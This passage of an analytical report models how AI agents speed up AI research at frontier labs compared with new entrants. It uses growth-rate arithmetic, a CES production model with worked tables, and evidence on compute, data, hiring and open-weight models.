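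If a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the total is 0.8. A lab whose methods became twice as good would then find improvements 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as fast. But it would need to find them twice as fast to keep the same percentage growth rate, so that rate would fall by 13%. If better agents raised c to 1.4, the total would be 1.1. The lab would then find improvements 2.14 times as fast, and its growth rate would rise by 7%.

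Shortages of other things the lab needs can lower c:

- **Human judgement.** Agents may write code well but choose poor experiments. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a tiny part of what its agents did in August.
- **Experimental compute.** Agents can propose thousands of tests, but each test needs chips. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model that month, researchers moved to other models and made up about 85% of the lost chip use within a week. They apparently had plenty of experiments waiting.
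- **Data.** A lab may run out of good material to train on. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most better methods also get more out of the same data, which would ease this shortage.

They estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised it by about 9%. Over ten points, 15% compounds to a fourfold gain and 9% to a 2.4-fold gain. They stress that the estimate is rough and that the gain per point has been rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

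### Why a better agent may not help a poor lab

A second model is more useful for comparing leaders with entrants. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work that a lab's compute can get out of it. Research output is:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

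L is the number of researchers, and α is the share of tasks AI can do. X is the work the lab's agents can do, measured in researchers. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, which means extra work on some tasks is a poor substitute for missing work on others. If a lab has too few agents to cover all the tasks AI can do, people do the rest and output is L + X.

Suppose two labs have 100 researchers each, but the leader can afford to run ten times as many agents:

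| Lab | Agents' work, in researchers | Output if AI can do 50% of tasks | Output if AI can do 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Leader | 1,000 | 428 | 790 |

The entrant gains nothing from the better model because it can't afford enough agents to use the new abilities, while the leader's output almost doubles. In practice a better model often also does more work for the same money, which would help the entrant. But the calculation leaves out compute for experiments, and an entrant usually has less of that as well.

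Tadepalli also asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra chips or staff. It kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. The main uncertainty was how fast labs learn to get more research out of the same compute. Existing estimates of that rate differ about tenfold.

### Whether the gap grows

Faster research can shorten an entrant's lag even while the gap in capability grows. Suppose the frontier used to gain 1.25 index points a month and agents double that to 2.5. An entrant starts 6.25 points behind, which was five months of progress at the old speed. A year later:

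| How much agents speed up the entrant | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 21 | 8.5 |
| 1.4-fold | 15 | 6.1 |
| 2-fold | 6 | 2.5 |

The entrant needs a speed-up of about 1.6 to keep its lag at five months. Even then, it would be about 12 points behind, almost twice as far as at the start.

The leaders have good reasons to expect a larger speed-up than entrants get. They can use a new model before anyone else can buy it, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders who look only at public models underestimate the acceleration. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The leaders can also run more agents and test more of their ideas. Anthropic's prospectus describes using Claude to build the next Claude as central to the company's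 competitive position, and OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Entrants benefit too, because they can use public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that these models are improving fast, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Agents may be especially good at helping a lab copy published work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. However, most frontier labs don't publish their code or data, so their work is harder to copy.

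An entrant can also avoid the leaders' prices and their restrictions on distillation by running an open-weight agent on its own chips. Those restrictions could cover the code and test problems that an agent writes. One open-weight model, DeepSeek's small V4.1 Flash, came fairly close to GPT-6 Astra in Thinking Machines Lab's programming test.

There is little direct evidence from late entrants of how much agents help. xAI is the closest case because it acquired Cursor's coding agent, but it changed so much else at the same time that the agents' contribution to its recovery can't be isolated. The same is true of Meta, and neither lab has published measurements like OpenAI's.

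Agents could also let an entrant hire fewer engineers. They already monitor training runs well, and OpenAI's researchers now ask colleagues for technical help in one of their main support channels less than half as often as they used to. But OpenAI's agents work inside a large, established codebase, and a new lab would first need people to build one.

The hiring records are too old to settle this. OpenAI and Anthropic were still advertising research jobs in March 2026, when the median OpenAI researcher was using only $14 of agent time a day. Newer job postings from leaders and entrants would be more useful, especially if they showed whether labs were hiring fewer engineers per researcher.
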